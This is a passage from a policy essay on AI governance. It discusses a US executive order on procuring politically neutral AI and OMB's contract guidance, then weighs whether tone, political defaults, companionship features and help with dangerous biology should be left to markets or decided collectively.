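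The order combines a vote with a purchase. Americans elected the president who set the terms, and the government buys models under those terms. Companies can still sell other models to private buyers, and the order says the government should hesitate to regulate those models. But taxpayers cannot withhold their share of the price, and a federal employee who dislikes the chosen model cannot buy a different one for work.

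On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order (*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, 2025). Agencies had to update their internal policies by 11 March 2026 and revise existing contracts, according to Government Executive (2025). Kraus (2025), in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, describes the new contract terms as transparency requirements. According to CDO Magazine, vendors can provide summaries of their training or evaluation scores, and agencies are not to ask for the model's parameters. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

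These terms could affect private users too. Suppose a federal contract is worth 100 to a provider, and building a separate government version would cost 30. If changing the model for everyone would reduce other sales by only 10, the provider will change it for everyone. The option to comply through disclosure reduces this pressure, because a provider may be able to keep its model and publish more about it.

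Supporters of the order can reasonably say that a buyer may specify what it wants, and that it is sensible for a government to want accuracy. The order cites, as an example of inaccuracy, an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. The order's definition of neutrality is harder to defend as neutral, because the only ideological dogma it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion". A later president could use the same power to name a different dogma. An election gives a president the authority to choose what the government buys, but it doesn't make the president's definition of neutrality acceptable to people who voted for someone else.

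### Four decisions

Three questions help to sort particular decisions. Can people have separate outcomes? Does the choice affect anyone else? Can users judge what they are getting? Four decisions give quite different answers:

| Decision | Separate outcomes? | Others affected? | Can users judge quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Yes, cheaply | Usually very little | Yes, except for flattery |
| Default political stance | Only for those who change it | Other citizens | Poorly |
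| Companionship features | Yes | Children, and sometimes family | In part |
| Help with dangerous biology | No | Potentially everyone | No |

Tone suits a market best because it raises no problem on any of the three questions, except when it is flattering. Users may mistake flattery for honest advice, and it can hurt the people they quarrel with. No vote on everyone's tone is needed to address this. Requiring providers to test for sycophancy and publish the results would let users choose with better information, and the default could be the version that tests show to be more candid.

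An assistant's default political stance suits a market less well. A slight slant in a default is hard to detect, especially for someone who shares it, and it could influence an election whose result binds people who have never used the assistant. A simple majority vote would be worse, since the winners could use the default to help them win again. OpenAI said in 2023 that its raters should not favour any political group and that any remaining biases were "bugs, not features". That is a sensible aim, but neither a company nor a government should be the only judge of whether a model meets it. A better test is whether people from opposing sides accept the same answers as fair. The vote on Anthropic's principles similarly required support from two opinion groups. Users who want a conservative or socialist assistant could still choose one, as they choose newspapers, as long as the assistant made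 its slant plain.

Companionship features, such as a chatbot that remembers a user's troubles and expresses affection for her, need different treatment for adults and children. Each adult can choose whether to use them, and a neighbour's disapproval is a poor reason to stop her, as the example of Prude and Lewd suggested. A user knows whether she enjoys the conversations, but she is less able to judge whether they will leave her lonelier in a year or whether the provider will withdraw a companion she has come to depend on. Legislators could require providers to give notice before removing a companion, and ban designs that make users feel guilty for leaving. Many users might vote for such rules to protect themselves, even if they would not pay extra for a product that followed them.

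What a child buys is weak evidence of what is good for her, and her parents may not know what the chatbot tells her, so it makes sense to set the limits for children collectively. Enforcing those limits may require all adult users to prove their age and give up some privacy. The same collective decision should therefore cover how providers check age and what they may do with the information.

Help with dangerous biology, such as instructions for making a pathogen more contagious, is unsuitable for a market. The victims take no part in the sale, and one willing provider is enough to make the help available even if all the others refuse. If ten providers each independently have a 90% chance of continuing to refuse, the chance that all ten will is about 35%. Krier says that someone who intends to release a pathogen is not a market participant to bargain with, and he leaves such risks to the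 state.

A poll of a provider's customers would leave out most of the people at risk, and even in a vote of the whole public, few people could judge whether a particular laboratory technique is dangerous. Voters or their representatives could instead decide how much risk to accept and appoint specialists, whom they could hold to account, to set the technical limits. The specialists would need to allow for vaccine researchers, perhaps by giving verified laboratories access that other users don't have. A law passed in one country would still not bind a provider in another, and a pathogen could cross the border. Governments would need to agree on a common minimum standard, and each would be tempted to leave enforcement to the others.
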